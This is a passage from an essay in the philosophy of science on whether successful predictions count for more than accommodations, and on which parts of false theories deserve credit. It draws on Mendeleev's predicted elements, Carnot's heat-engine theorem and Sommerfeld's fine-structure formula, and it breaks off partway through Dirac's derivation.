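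Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium from the light it gives off when heated, without knowing that Mendeleev had predicted it. Mendeleev read about the discovery, announced that gallium was his eka-aluminium, and insisted that Lecoq de Boisbaudran had measured it badly. Slate's *Blogging the Periodic Table* describes this claim as largely without evidence, but Lecoq de Boisbaudran had to publish new figures for the weight and density, which agreed better with Mendeleev's.

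The other two discoverers were not guided by Mendeleev's predictions either. Lars Fredrik Nilson, who found scandium, had never heard of him, according to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*. When Clemens Winkler found germanium, Mendeleev first put it in the wrong place in his table, and other chemists recognised it as eka-silicon. So the periodic law deserves no historical credit for the discovery of these elements, whereas Galle found Neptune by looking where Le Verrier had calculated it would be. This doesn't reduce the law's evidential credit, because the elements matched Mendeleev's descriptions however they were found.

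### The predictions that failed

Mendeleev predicted many more elements than the famous three. *Mendeleev's predictions* (Stewart 2018) discusses fifteen, of which eight exist. The other five successes were technetium, rhenium, polonium, francium and protactinium, for which Mendeleev gave little more than an atomic weight. Five of the failures were supposed relatives of molybdenum, niobium, cadmium, iodine and caesium, with atomic weights from 140 to 175. The other two were the ether and coronium, which astronomers had proposed to explain a green line in the light of the Sun's corona. That line comes from iron.

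By 1904 Mendeleev had decided that the ether of the wave theory was a gas much lighter than hydrogen, and he calculated its weight from the noble gases, which hardly react with anything. Xenon is 1.56 times as heavy as krypton, krypton is 2.15 times as heavy as argon, and argon is about 9.5 times as heavy as helium. Mendeleev continued the series by guessing that helium was 23.6 times as heavy as the ether, which gave the ether an atomic weight of 0.17. Scerri and Worrall note that he worked out this prediction as carefully as his successful ones.

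Eric Scerri, a philosopher of chemistry, has described Mendeleev's overall record as about half right and not outstanding. Stewart thinks this is unfair because the five failures between atomic weights 140 and 175 came from a single mistake. Mendeleev's columns had no room for the lanthanides, a series of metals that behave much alike, so he expected elements resembling lighter ones where none exist. This is a reasonable defence, but the successes were not independent either. Gallium and germanium are neighbours, and anyone who had the pattern right in that part of the table could have predicted both.

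Mendeleev also used the table to revise the atomic weights of known elements. Chemists later confirmed his new weight for beryllium from the density of its gaseous chloride. But he was wrong about tellurium, whose chemical properties put it before iodine even though it is heavier. In his 1889 lecture *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, he repeated his claim of twenty years earlier that tellurium's weight must lie between 123 and 126, but the actual value is 127.6.

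### Coin tosses and archers

Predictivism is the view that predictions count for more than accommodations. John Stuart Mill rejected it in 1843, writing that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar". In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) defends it with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, repeats the results, and predicts heads for the hundredth toss. That prediction has about a 1/2 chance of being right. Another person writes down a hundred results in advance, also ending in heads, and the first 99 tosses all match. Most people would now bet on heads, although both people gave the same sequence and the same 99 results agree with it.

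Maher argues that the advance predictions are evidence of a reliable method. Suppose there was a one in a million chance that the predictor could foresee coin tosses. A guesser would get 99 tosses right with a probability of (1/2)^99, so the likelihood ratio is 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. This raises the odds that the predictor has a reliable method to about 6 × 10^23 to 1. For someone who saw the tosses first, the likelihood ratio is 1, because anybody can repeat known results. Ten correct predictions would have a ratio of 1,024, which would leave the odds at about a thousand to one against a reliable method.

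Maher thinks something similar happened in chemistry. Chemists had regarded the search for numerical patterns among the elements as little better than guessing, and when John Newlands presented an earlier periodic scheme in 1866, somebody asked whether he had tried arranging the elements alphabetically. According to Maher, after gallium and scandium were discovered, chemists expected to find germanium too. The evidence had grown only from 62 elements to 64, so he concludes that Mendeleev's method must have impressed them.

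The simplest version of Maher's proof assumes that a method is either perfectly reliable or no better than chance, and Mendeleev's was neither. Maher later extended the argument to intermediate cases. Marc Lange raised a more serious objection by changing the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it then makes little difference whether somebody predicted the tosses or watched them, because the sequence suggests what comes next. The elements seem more like Lange's tosses than Maher's, because chemists could already see that each of the seven elements from lithium to fluorine resembles its counterpart in the seven from sodium to chlorine.

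Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. If a theorist designed a theory to fit a fact, that explains why it fits. If the theory fits without having been designed to, this suggests the theorist's way of choosing theories is reliably aimed at the truth. White argues that this evidence of reliability remains useful even to scientists who know all the other evidence, because they cannot be certain how reliable their own methods are.

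Mendeleev's judgement deserves some of this credit. The German chemist Lothar Meyer had essentially the same table, but he thought it would be rash to change accepted atomic weights on such an uncertain basis, and he predicted no new elements. The discovery of gallium supported the pattern in both men's tables equally. It also showed that Mendeleev had been right to trust the pattern as much as he did. Barnes develops this into a general account, in which what matters is how strongly someone endorsed a theory, and on what evidence, before the result came in.

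Peter Lipton argues that predictions count for more because a scientist who already knows the answer can fudge a theory to produce it, making the theory less coherent. Nobody can do this with an unknown answer. Mendeleev did something like this after gallium turned out to melt in the hand. He wrote that the lightest metal in magnesium's column is the hardest to melt, while in the columns of sulphur and chlorine the heaviest element is. Aluminium's column lies between them, so he reasoned that its middle member, gallium, should melt most easily. Scerri and Worrall found no evidence that this explanation satisfied anyone. Chemists could see that it was contrived just by reading it, so they did not need to know when Mendeleev had thought of it. Knowing when an explanation was devised matters more when readers cannot easily see the fudging.

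### Overfitting

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober describe more exactly how accommodation can go wrong. Measurements contain errors, and a theory that matches them too closely may be matching the errors. Statisticians call this *overfitting*.

Suppose a spring stretches by 2 cm for each weight hung on it. Somebody measures the stretch for one, two, three and four weights, but each measurement is off by half a centimetre, so the results are 2.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 7.5 cm. The best straight line through these points misses some of them by 0.6 cm, while a cubic curve, which can bend twice, passes through all four. For five weights, the true stretch is 10 cm, but the straight line predicts 9.5 cm and the cubic predicts 2.5 cm.

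Hitchcock and Sober use a score called the Akaike information criterion to decide when a better fit is worth having. It estimates how well a type of curve will predict new data:

score = log P(data given the best curve of that type) − k

Here log is the natural logarithm and k is the number of adjustable quantities in the curve. A straight line has two, its slope and its height, while a cubic has four. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the cubic gains 1.6 from its better fit but loses 2 for its extra quantities, so the line scores 0.4 higher.

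Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie fits a theory to all of it. If outsiders can see both theories and calculate their scores, they have no reason to care which scientist made predictions. If they can't, Penny's success is a sign that she has not overfitted. Douglas and Magnus think that prediction stays useful even when somebody can calculate the scores, partly because the scoring formula depends on assumptions that may not hold.

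The score would not have helped with the periodic table, because nobody knows how to count Mendeleev's choices as a number k. He produced at least 65 versions of the table, and he could change where a row began or alter an atomic weight he distrusted. A chemist who worried that Mendeleev had arranged the elements until a pattern appeared therefore had good reason to wait and see whether new elements would fit.

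### Whether the theory needed the result

John Worrall, a philosopher of science, thinks that a result's support for a theory depends on whether somebody had to use the result to build the theory, not on when the result was found. A result that nobody used is *use-novel*, even if everybody knew about it. The motion of Mercury's perihelion was use-novel for general relativity, and it counted heavily in the theory's favour.

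Scientists do use a result when they apply the wave theory of light to a sodium lamp. The theory does not specify the wavelength of the lamp's yellow light, so physicists shine the light through two slits, measure the bright and dark fringes, and calculate the wavelength from them. The fringes are excellent evidence for that wavelength if one already accepts the wave theory, but they give no extra reason to accept it. If the same wavelength then correctly predicts the fringes in a one-slit experiment, that result supports the wave theory as well.

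Scerri and Worrall apply this to gallium. Lecoq de Boisbaudran worked independently of Mendeleev, so he could just as easily have discovered gallium in 1868. They find it "frankly bizarre" to suppose that gallium would then have supported the periodic law much less. They seem right if Mendeleev would have drawn up the same table even if he had known of gallium. But he adjusted his tables while looking at the elements he knew, and it is hard to tell which of them he needed to arrive at the table.

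Their best example is argon, which Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced in 1895. Nobody had predicted it from the periodic law, and the table had no free place for an element with its atomic weight of about 39.9. Mendeleev suggested that it was really nitrogen with three atoms in each molecule. Rayleigh and Ramsay considered whether it was a mixture of two elements with weights of 37 and 82, in exactly the proportions needed to give the measured average. No other evidence supported either suggestion, and neither was widely accepted.

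Instead, chemists added a new column for argon, helium and their relatives. This change had consequences that people could check, although it may look like the same sort of rescue. The new elements had to fit between the existing columns without spoiling the pattern, and in 1897 Ramsay argued that the pattern would be more convincing with another gas, of atomic weight 20. The next year, he and Morris Travers found neon, which has that weight. In this case the periodic law does deserve some historical credit.

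Scerri and Worrall say that the weight of each new gas also had to lie between those of its neighbours. Argon failed this test because potassium, which comes after it, is lighter, at 39.1. Mendeleev's 1904 table gives argon a weight of 38, which would have solved the problem if it had been correct.

Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, objects that Worrall has two different views. On the first, support depends on whether the theorist actually used the result to build the theory. Outsiders often can't find this out, but they can be sure that nobody used a result that was still unknown, so new results do have an advantage. On the second, support depends on whether the theory has an adjustable part that the result could set, so it doesn't matter how the theorist worked or when the result became known.

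A result used to form a hypothesis can still be evidence for it. Deborah Mayo gives the example of averaging a class's exam scores and then hypothesizing that the class average is that number. The hypothesis is bound to fit the scores because it was calculated from them, yet the scores still prove it.

### Doubts about any advantage

Schindler surveyed 492 scientists and found that most of the natural scientists, but not the social scientists, preferred theories that had predicted something new. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, argues that there is no good case for such a general preference. Overfitting and fudging are real dangers, but prediction has its own problems, and a theory can often make up for a lack of predictions by accommodating more evidence. Syrjänen also argues that when many scientists compete to make predictions over a long period, success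 is an unreliable guide to truth, which is plausible given how many planets astronomers predicted beyond Neptune.

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, goes further and argues that accommodation is sometimes better, because it suggests that nobody manipulated or fabricated the data to suit the theory. Gallium is a test of this idea, since Lecoq de Boisbaudran changed his figures after Mendeleev had said what they should be. Scerri and Worrall think it extremely unlikely that he adjusted them to please Mendeleev, because he kept insisting that the prediction had played no part in his discovery. Modern measurements also agree with the corrected density.

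Syrjänen seems right that prediction has no special power. Lipton, and Hitchcock and Sober, argue that it helps protect against faults in a theory that outsiders might not notice. This protection matters less when outsiders can inspect the theory directly. Maher and White add that prediction is evidence about the person or method behind the theory. That evidence can justify more confidence in the next prediction, but only if failed predictions are counted too.

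### What persuaded the chemists

Maher and Lipton both say that chemists paid much more attention to Mendeleev's predictions than to the known elements his table accommodated. Lipton wrote, "Sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions." Both writers' main evidence is the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society gave Mendeleev in 1882, after the discoveries of gallium and scandium.

Scerri and Worrall looked up the citation. The Society had awarded the medal to Mendeleev jointly with Meyer, who had predicted no elements. The citation does not mention new elements, but praises the "marvellous regularity" with which properties recur among elements that chemists already knew.

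The historian Stephen Brush examined 244 chemistry textbooks published between 1871 and 1890. Of these, 76 mention the periodic law and 43 mention its successful predictions. Brush concluded that the law attracted little attention until the discovery of gallium, and that a predicted element counted for more than a known one, though "not thirty-one times as much". But he ranked the predictions third among the chemists' reasons for accepting the law, after its fit with the known elements (first) and the corrected atomic weights (second).

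Scerri and Worrall reply that 33 of the 76 textbooks leave out the predictions, which would be strange if the predictions were the best evidence. But books from before 1875 could not have reported any success, which weakens this argument. Of the 32 books from 1886 to 1890 that mention the periodic law, 24 include the predictions. That is a lot of attention for three elements out of more than sixty, though textbook authors may have included the predictions because they make a good story.

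In 1877 the English chemist William Crookes wrote that chemists must await eka-silicon "with anxious interest" because of what it would show about the theory. So Crookes thought the prediction mattered, but he did not assume it would succeed. In the same article he said that the known elements strongly supported the arrangement. Overall, the record fits Brush's ranking better than Lipton's remark.

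### From atomic weight to atomic number

Mendeleev's lecture of 1889 repeated another conclusion from 1869, that "the magnitude of the atomic weight determines the character of the element". This turned out to be false. In 1913 the physicist Henry Moseley measured the X-rays that elements give off when electrons strike them. The square root of the frequency of the main X-ray line rises by nearly the same amount from each element to the next:

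√ν ≈ K(Z − 1)

Here ν is the frequency, K is a constant and Z is the element's *atomic number*, a whole number that gives its place in the sequence. Physicists now know that Z is the number of protons in the nucleus. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these varieties are called isotopes. An element's atomic weight is an average over the isotopes found on Earth.

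Tellurium has 52 protons and iodine has 53, so tellurium comes first, as its chemistry requires. Tellurium is heavier because most of its atoms belong to heavy isotopes. Argon comes before potassium but is heavier for the same reason. Mendeleev placed tellurium correctly, but he was wrong to conclude that chemists had weighed it incorrectly.

The discovery of gallium was good evidence for the recurring pattern of properties, which chemists still accept, but not for the idea that weight determines an element's character. Weight and atomic number put the elements in almost the same order, and a chemist using atomic numbers would have left the same two gaps between zinc (30) and arsenic (33). The prediction therefore didn't depend on weight being fundamental, even though Mendeleev had used weights to find the pattern.

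Moseley's work also made the gaps much easier to identify. The atomic weights in Mendeleev's 1904 table rise unevenly, by 4.0, 3.3, 0.7 and 2.9 from scandium to manganese, so a large step does not show that an element is missing. The French chemist Adolphe Wurtz had complained in 1881 that cobalt and nickel have almost the same weight, and that the table would not have led chemists to cobalt if they had not already known of it. Iron has atomic number 26 and nickel has 28, so there must be an element between them. The lanthanides fill every number from 57 to 71, which leaves no room for the five elements Mendeleev had expected there.

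## Carnot's theorem, a correct result from a false theory of heat

Mendeleev's mistake about atomic weight did little harm to his predictions. Sadi Carnot, a French army officer, made a more basic mistake, about the nature of heat. In 1824 he published a theorem about heat engines that physicists still use, but he derived it from the caloric theory, which held that heat is a fluid that nobody can create or destroy. Heat is actually a form of energy, and an engine turns some of it into work.

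### An engine as a waterfall

Supporters of the caloric theory thought caloric was a fluid whose particles repel one another, so it spreads from hot bodies to cold ones. They also thought some caloric could lie hidden in a substance without warming it. This explained why boiling water absorbs heat without getting hotter, and why air heats when a piston compresses it, since compression would force hidden caloric out.

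Carnot wanted to know whether there was a limit to the work an engine could get from heat, and whether air or alcohol vapour might do better than steam. In a steam engine, a furnace boils water, the steam pushes a piston, and cold water then condenses the steam and becomes warmer. In *Reflections on the motive power of heat*, Carnot concluded that the engine uses up no heat and only carries it from the furnace to the cold water. He compared this to a waterfall, which can drive a machine without using up any water. A waterfall's power depends on how much water falls and how far, and he thought an engine's power likewise depends on how much heat, or caloric, it carries and on the difference in temperature.

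He then described an ideal engine, consisting of air in a cylinder with a piston, a hot body and a cold body. It runs in four stages:

1. The air touches the hot body and expands, taking in heat and staying at the same temperature.
2. The air continues to expand without touching either body, and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The air touches the cold body while the piston compresses it, and gives up heat.
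4. The piston compresses the air further, away from both bodies, until it is as hot as it was at the start.

The air pushes harder when it is hotter, so the expansion yields more work than the compression uses. Heat never passes directly between bodies at different temperatures, so the engine wastes no chance to produce work. This also makes the engine *reversible*. When it runs backwards, it uses as much work as it produces running forwards, and it carries the same amount of heat from the cold body to the hot one.

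### Two engines joined together

Suppose that the reversible engine yields 400 units of work by carrying 1,000 units of heat from the hot body to the cold one, and that a better engine yields 500 units from the same heat. The better engine could use 400 units of its work to drive the reversible engine backwards, which would return all 1,000 units of heat to the hot body. Everything would then be as it was at the start, except that 100 units of work would have come from nothing, and the two engines could repeat this for ever. Carnot called such a creation of power "entirely contrary to ideas now accepted", so the better engine cannot exist.

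The argument works for any substance that can expand and contract. Two reversible engines working between the same temperatures must produce the same work from the same heat. Air therefore has no advantage over steam in principle, and the maximum work from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures.

### Clausius's repair

In the 1840s the English physicist James Joule showed that mechanical work produces a proportional amount of heat, which meant that heat was not conserved. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, saw the conflict with Carnot's theory but kept Carnot's assumption for the time being, because giving it up led to "innumerable other difficulties". In 1850 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius, in *On the Moving Force of Heat*, argued that only the claim "no heat is lost" had to be dropped. An engine could turn part of its heat into work and carry the rest to the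 cold body.

We can now join the two engines again. When run forwards, the reversible engine takes 1,000 units of heat from the hot body, turns 400 into work and passes 600 to the cold body. The better engine turns half its heat into work, so it produces 400 units of work from 800 units of heat and passes the other 400 to the cold body. This work is just enough to drive the reversible engine backwards, so that it takes 600 units of heat from the cold body and delivers 1,000 to the hot one. No work is left over and the total energy has not changed, but 200 units of heat have moved from the cold body to the hot one.

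Carnot's principle that work cannot be created from nothing does not rule out a pair of engines whose only effect is to move heat from cold to hot. To rule it out, Clausius needed another principle. He pointed out that heat everywhere tends to even out differences in temperature, which such a pair of engines would contradict. His principle became one form of the second law of thermodynamics.

| | Carnot, 1824 | Clausius, 1850 |
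|---|---|---|
| What happens to the heat | The engine carries all of it to the cold body | The engine turns some into work and carries the rest |
| Ideal engine | Reversible | Reversible |
| What a better engine would make possible | Work from nothing | Heat moving from cold to hot with no work done |
| Conclusion | No engine beats a reversible one | No engine beats a reversible one |

Clausius also worked out the limit for a very small difference in temperature. For any difference, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is:

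efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

The temperatures are in kelvins, which are degrees Celsius plus 273. Between 100 °C and 0 °C the limit is 1 − 273/373, or about 0.268. An engine that takes in 1,000 joules can therefore produce at most 268 joules of work, and at least 732 joules must go to the cold body. Carnot correctly concluded that the same amount of heat can yield more work in falling from 50 °C to 0 °C than from 100 °C to 50 °C. The limits are 0.155 for the lower fall and 0.134 for the upper one.

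Some of Carnot's other results were wrong. He considered a gas that expands while hot, cools by one degree, contracts and warms up again. If heat is conserved, the gas must give up as much heat as it takes in. Carnot concluded from this that the specific heat of a gas (the heat needed to warm it by one degree) rises by an equal amount each time its volume doubles. But the gas turns some of the heat into work, and the specific heat of a gas such as air hardly depends on its volume. Clausius noted that constant specific heats fitted his own theory but were incompatible with Carnot's.

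The caloric theory deserves only some of the historical credit for the theorem. According to *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics* (2022), by the philosopher of science John Norton, Carnot adapted his method from his father Lazare's theory of machines. Lazare had assumed, also wrongly, that matter consists of hard bodies that lose motion when they collide, and he had looked for ways to reduce those losses.

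### Laudan's list

Scientific realists hold that our most successful theories are at least roughly true, even about things nobody can observe. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan replied with a list of theories that had been successful but were false, including the caloric theory, the ether, the phlogiston theory of burning and the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy. Laudan guessed that there were half a dozen such theories for every successful one we still accept.

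The list does not show that success is poor evidence of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* gives an example based on an argument by Peter Lewis. Suppose that one theory in 50 is true, that true theories always succeed, and that false ones succeed 5 percent of the time. Success then has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of truth, but the probability that a successful theory is true is only:

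0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29

Most successful theories would be false simply because most theories are false. Laudan's examples were also not a random sample. Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that scientists still accepted 72 percent of them and had abandoned 15 percent. But this sample cannot show how many of the accepted theories will last.

In the 1990s, Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos gave a different answer, called selective realism. They credit only the parts of a theory responsible for its success. A *working part* is a premise needed to derive the successful result. An *idle part*, like Fresnel's ether, can be removed or replaced without losing the result. If the working parts of past theories survive in current ones, Laudan's examples are much less worrying.

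### Was the conservation of heat idle?

In *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat*, Psillos (1994) argued that Carnot's theory did not depend on heat being a material substance. This is correct, because the argument about the two engines never mentions particles of caloric or their repulsion. Psillos later wrote that Carnot had not used the conservation of heat to establish his law. In *Small-r realism*, Norton (2026) calls this a mistake. Carnot thought heat must pass to a cold body because he thought the engine could not consume it. Someone who believed that heat can turn into work would naturally expect a perfect engine to convert all of it.

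Norton is right about how Carnot reasoned. In the first example, the extra 100 units of work come from nothing only because all the heat is back where it started. If heat can turn into work, the extra work could have come from heat in the cold body.

Under a test Psillos proposed for such cases, a premise is indispensable if the prediction does not follow without it and no available, independently motivated premise consistent with the rest can replace it. By this test the conservation of heat was dispensable in 1850, when Clausius had a replacement, but seems to have been indispensable in 1824, when nobody had one. Lyons (2006), in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera*, criticises the test in detail, partly for leaving open when the replacement has to be available.

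Peter Vickers and Mario Alai have since revised the test so that a premise gets no credit if it helps only by implying something weaker that would have been enough. The revised test fits Carnot's case fairly well. Suppose someone could move heat from a cold body to a hot one without doing work. On the caloric theory, the heat could then flow back through an engine, producing work and leaving everything else unchanged. Carnot's premises therefore imply Clausius's principle, and the theorem follows from that principle on either theory of heat. So Carnot's theory implied a true claim, although he needed the false one to reach it.

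Vickers worries that this trimming might continue until only a theory's mathematics is left, which is close to what John Worrall recommends. Worrall's main example is Fresnel's wave theory of light. The bright spot of 1819 appears because every point on the edge of a round disk is equally far from the centre of its shadow, so waves that bend around the edge arrive there in step. This remains true in James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, in which light is a wave in electric and magnetic fields instead of a vibration in a mechanical ether. Maxwell's theory also gives the same equations Fresnel derived for reflected light, such as R/I = tan(i − r)/tan(i + r), where I and R are the strengths of the incoming and reflected vibrations and i and r are the angles of incidence and refraction. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure, and that structure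 is what survives. He admitted that the example is unusual, because old equations more often survive only as approximations. Clausius kept the equations that expressed Carnot's theorem, but he had to reject Carnot's equation that set the heat entering a gas equal to the heat leaving it.

### Hindsight and false premises

The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that realists use current science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, so the two sets of parts are almost certain to match. In *No Refuge for Realism*, he argues that selective realism is unconvincing unless it comes with a test that people can apply in advance to identify the parts that don't contribute to a theory's success.

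Hindsight leaves a lot of freedom in how to interpret Carnot's caloric. In the example with 1,000 joules, dividing the heat that enters the engine by the temperature at which it enters gives 1000/373, and doing the same for the heat that leaves gives 732/273. Both are about 2.68, because this quantity, which Clausius later named entropy, passes through a reversible engine without loss. A generous historian could say that Carnot was describing entropy and was right all along, but friction creates entropy, whereas caloric was supposed to be conserved, and Carnot's false result about specific heats came from treating ordinary heat as conserved.

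Psillos replies that people can find the source of a theory's success before they have its replacement. Before general relativity, astronomers knew that Newton's law explained most of the movement of Mercury's perihelion, and Einstein had to recover that success in his own theory. This reply works for Newton's law, but physicists found the replacement for Carnot's premise only 26 years after his theorem. *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (Vickers 2013) gives a way to identify in advance at least some of the parts of a theory that contribute to its success and some that don't.

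Lyons also argues that scientists have derived successful predictions from plainly false premises. Johannes Kepler predicted that the Sun spins because he thought that planets naturally tend to rest, so the turning Sun must be pushing them around. The usual reply is that a success supports only the weakest premise sufficient to explain it. This works well for Neptune, because Le Verrier only needed to get its direction roughly right. It is harder to find a true premise in Kepler's argument that explains his success, because the planets would still orbit a Sun that did not spin. However, a guess that the Sun spins had a fair chance of being right anyway, so this success was weak evidence for his premises. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for a precise numerical success such as Arnold Sommerfeld's formula for the spectrum of hydrogen.

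### What a reader could have known in 1824

A careful reader of Carnot in 1824 could have seen, without knowing any later physics, that the proof gave no support to the idea of a fluid made of particles, and that it used the conservation of heat, which was open to doubt. *A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics* (Mendoza, 1961) describes the two experiments that histories usually cite against the conservation of heat. Count Rumford produced heat by boring cannon in 1798, and Humphry Davy rubbed pieces of ice together in 1799. Carnot himself mentioned that friction warms things, but according to Clausius he also wrote that to deny the conservation of heat "would be to reject the entire theory of heat".

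A physicist in 1825 could not have known Clausius's principle, and without it had little reason to expect Carnot's limit unless heat was conserved. Suppose experiments had confirmed the theorem that year, and the physicist had given this result a probability of 0.9 if heat is conserved and 0.1 if it is not. The likelihood ratio would have been 9 in favour of conservation. Clausius's derivation raises the second probability to about 0.9, which reduces the ratio to about 1. The physicist's mistake would have been the figure of 0.1, because the correct value depended on theories nobody had yet thought of.

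Testing other consequences of the conservation of heat might not have helped either. The most obvious one to test was Carnot's claim that the specific heat of a gas changes with its volume. François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard had already measured the specific heat of air at different densities, and their results seemed to Carnot to support his claim.

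## Sommerfeld's formula, derived from two different theories of the atom

In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld published a formula for the energy levels of hydrogen, which he derived by assuming that the electron orbits the nucleus as a planet orbits the sun. In 1928 Paul Dirac's theory of the electron gave exactly the same energies, although it has no such orbits and includes spin, a property that physicists introduced only in 1925. Sommerfeld's formula therefore survived a larger change in theory than Carnot's theorem, which Clausius kept by replacing one false premise.

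### Fine structure

Hot hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, which appear as separate lines when a prism spreads the light out. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained the lines by supposing that the electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, each with its own energy. When it drops to a lower orbit, the atom gives off light with a frequency equal to the lost energy divided by Planck's constant, h. The energy of orbit number n is:

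E = −hcRZ²/n²

Here c is the speed of light, Z is the atomic number, and R is the Rydberg constant, about 109,737 per centimetre. The energy is negative because it takes work to pull the electron away. Physicists often divide energies by hc and give the result per centimetre. In these units, the second level of hydrogen is 27,434 per centimetre below zero.

Albert Michelson had found in 1887 that the bright red line of hydrogen is two lines very close together. This splitting is called *fine structure*, and it means that some of the energy levels must be split too. Bohr's circular orbits gave only one energy for each n. He had considered elliptical orbits and the effects of relativity, but he had no rule for which ellipses were possible.

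### Sommerfeld's derivation

According to Eckert (2013), in *How Sommerfeld extended Bohr's model of the atom (1913-1916)*, Sommerfeld was first looking for an explanation of how electric and magnetic fields split spectral lines. An ellipse has both a size and a shape, so he used two quantum conditions:

∮ p(θ) dθ = kh

∮ p(r) dr = n(r)h

In these conditions p(θ) is the electron's angular momentum, p(r) is its momentum towards or away from the nucleus, and each integral covers one complete orbit. The first condition fixes the angular momentum at k times h/2π, where k is 1, 2, 3 and so on. Sommerfeld excluded k = 0 because it would send the electron straight through the nucleus. The second condition allows only certain orbit shapes, with n(r) = 0 for a circle. In ordinary mechanics the energy depends only on the sum n = k + n(r), so the ellipses have the same energies as Bohr's circles and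 the energy levels don't split.

Relativity separates them. Barley, Ruffing and Suslov (2025), in *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective*, set out the calculation, which starts from the relativistic relation between energy and momentum:

(E + Ze²/r)² = p²c² + m²c⁴

The electron has mass m, charge e and momentum p, and r is its distance from the nucleus. The solution is an ellipse that slowly turns, as Mercury's orbit does:

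1/r = [1 + ε cos(ωθ)] / [a(1 − ε²)]

Here a is half the length of the ellipse and ε is its eccentricity. The number ω is slightly less than 1, so the electron has to travel a little more than a full circle before it is closest to the nucleus again. The first quantum condition gives ω = √(1 − α²Z²/k²), where α = 2πe²/hc is the *fine-structure constant*, about 1/137. For k = 1 in hydrogen, the ellipse turns by about 35 arcseconds on each orbit. The second condition fixes the shape, through 1/(1 − ε²) = (1 + n(r)/ωk)². Putting both into the energy equation gives Sommerfeld's formula:

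E = mc² / √(1 + α²Z²/N²), where N = n(r) + √(k² − α²Z²)

This total includes the energy mc² that the electron has at rest. Without it, the formula for light atoms is very nearly:

E ≈ −(hcRZ²/n²) × [1 + (α²Z²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)]

The first part is Bohr's energy, and the square bracket is a small correction that depends on k. In the second level, k can be 1 or 2, so n/k − 3/4 is either 1.25 or 0.25. The two energies therefore differ by:

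Rα²/16 = 109,737 × 0.00005325 / 16 ≈ 0.365 per centimetre

This is about one part in 75,000 of the energy of the level.

### Paschen's helium and Glitscher's test

The atoms in hot hydrogen move so fast that they blur its lines, making such a small splitting hard to measure. But the splitting grows as the fourth power of Z, so it should be 16 times as large in helium atoms that have lost one of their two electrons. Friedrich Paschen, a spectroscopist in Tübingen, studied the 468.6-nanometre line of this ionized helium. In May 1916 he wrote to Sommerfeld that his measurements were "in wonderful agreement with your fine structures". When he converted them to hydrogen, he got a splitting of 0.3645 per centimetre, with an uncertainty of 0.0045. Sommerfeld also found that pairs of X-ray lines from much heavier elements followed nearly the same fourth-power rule.

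Eckert explains that the January 1916 version of the theory left some room for adjustment. It contained an undetermined constant, because Sommerfeld was unsure where the integral should begin and end for an orbit that does not close. Sommerfeld specified the constant only in a later appendix. The astronomer Karl Schwarzschild soon got the same result using a general method from celestial mechanics that left nothing to adjust.

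Physicists took the agreement as support for the orbits. Einstein wrote to Sommerfeld, "Only through them [Sommerfeld's analyses of the spectrum] Bohr's idea becomes entirely convincing". Bohr withdrew a paper of his own to think everything through again.

They also took it as support for relativity. Max Abraham had proposed that the electron is a rigid sphere whose mass grows with its speed, but by a different rule from Einstein's. Physicists had tried to decide between the two rules by deflecting fast electrons, but precise measurements were difficult. Wilhelm Lenz, Sommerfeld's assistant, suggested in a letter from the front that fine structure might settle the matter, and Karl Glitscher, a doctoral student in Munich, did the calculation in 1917.

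Glitscher kept Sommerfeld's orbits and quantum conditions but used Abraham's formulas for momentum and energy. The splitting came out only four-fifths as large as Sommerfeld's, or about 0.29 per centimetre for hydrogen. For Abraham's theory to match Paschen's measurements, α had to be at least 0.00798. Even with the most favourable values he could choose for the electron's charge and Planck's constant, Glitscher got only 0.00765. In a letter to Friedrich Adler, Einstein (1918) listed this work among three recent papers that had "securely proven, so to speak," the relativistic equations for the electron.

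### Dirac's derivation

In 1925 Erwin Schrödinger began to describe the electron as a wave. Only certain waves can persist around a nucleus, and each has a definite energy, so the theory needs no orbits. Schrödinger first tried an equation that included relativity. It gives the same formula as Sommerfeld's except that N is:

N = n(r) + ½ + √((l + ½)² − α²Z²)

Here l, which can be 0, 1, 2 and so on, measures the angular momentum of the wave. In the approximate formula, l + ½ replaces k. For the second level, n/(l + ½) is either 4 or 4/3, whereas Sommerfeld's n/k is either 2 or 1. The splitting is therefore 8/3 times Sommerfeld's, or about 0.97 per centimetre, which is clearly wrong. In a 1956 letter quoted in *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions* (Suslov, 2024), Schrödinger recalled withdrawing the paper and replacing it with a treatment that left out relativity.

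Dirac started from the same relation between energy and momentum but wanted an equation in which the energy was not squared. For an electron far from any nucleus, he wrote:

E = c(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + a₃p₃) + bmc²

The three p's are the momentum in three perpendicular directions. Squaring the right-hand side gives back p²c² + m²c⁴ only if a₁, a₂, a₃ and b each square to 1 and the product of any two changes sign when their order is reversed, as in a₁a₂ = −a₂a₁. Four-by-four arrays of numbers can meet these conditions, but ordinary numbers cannot. With these arrays, the electron's wave has four components.

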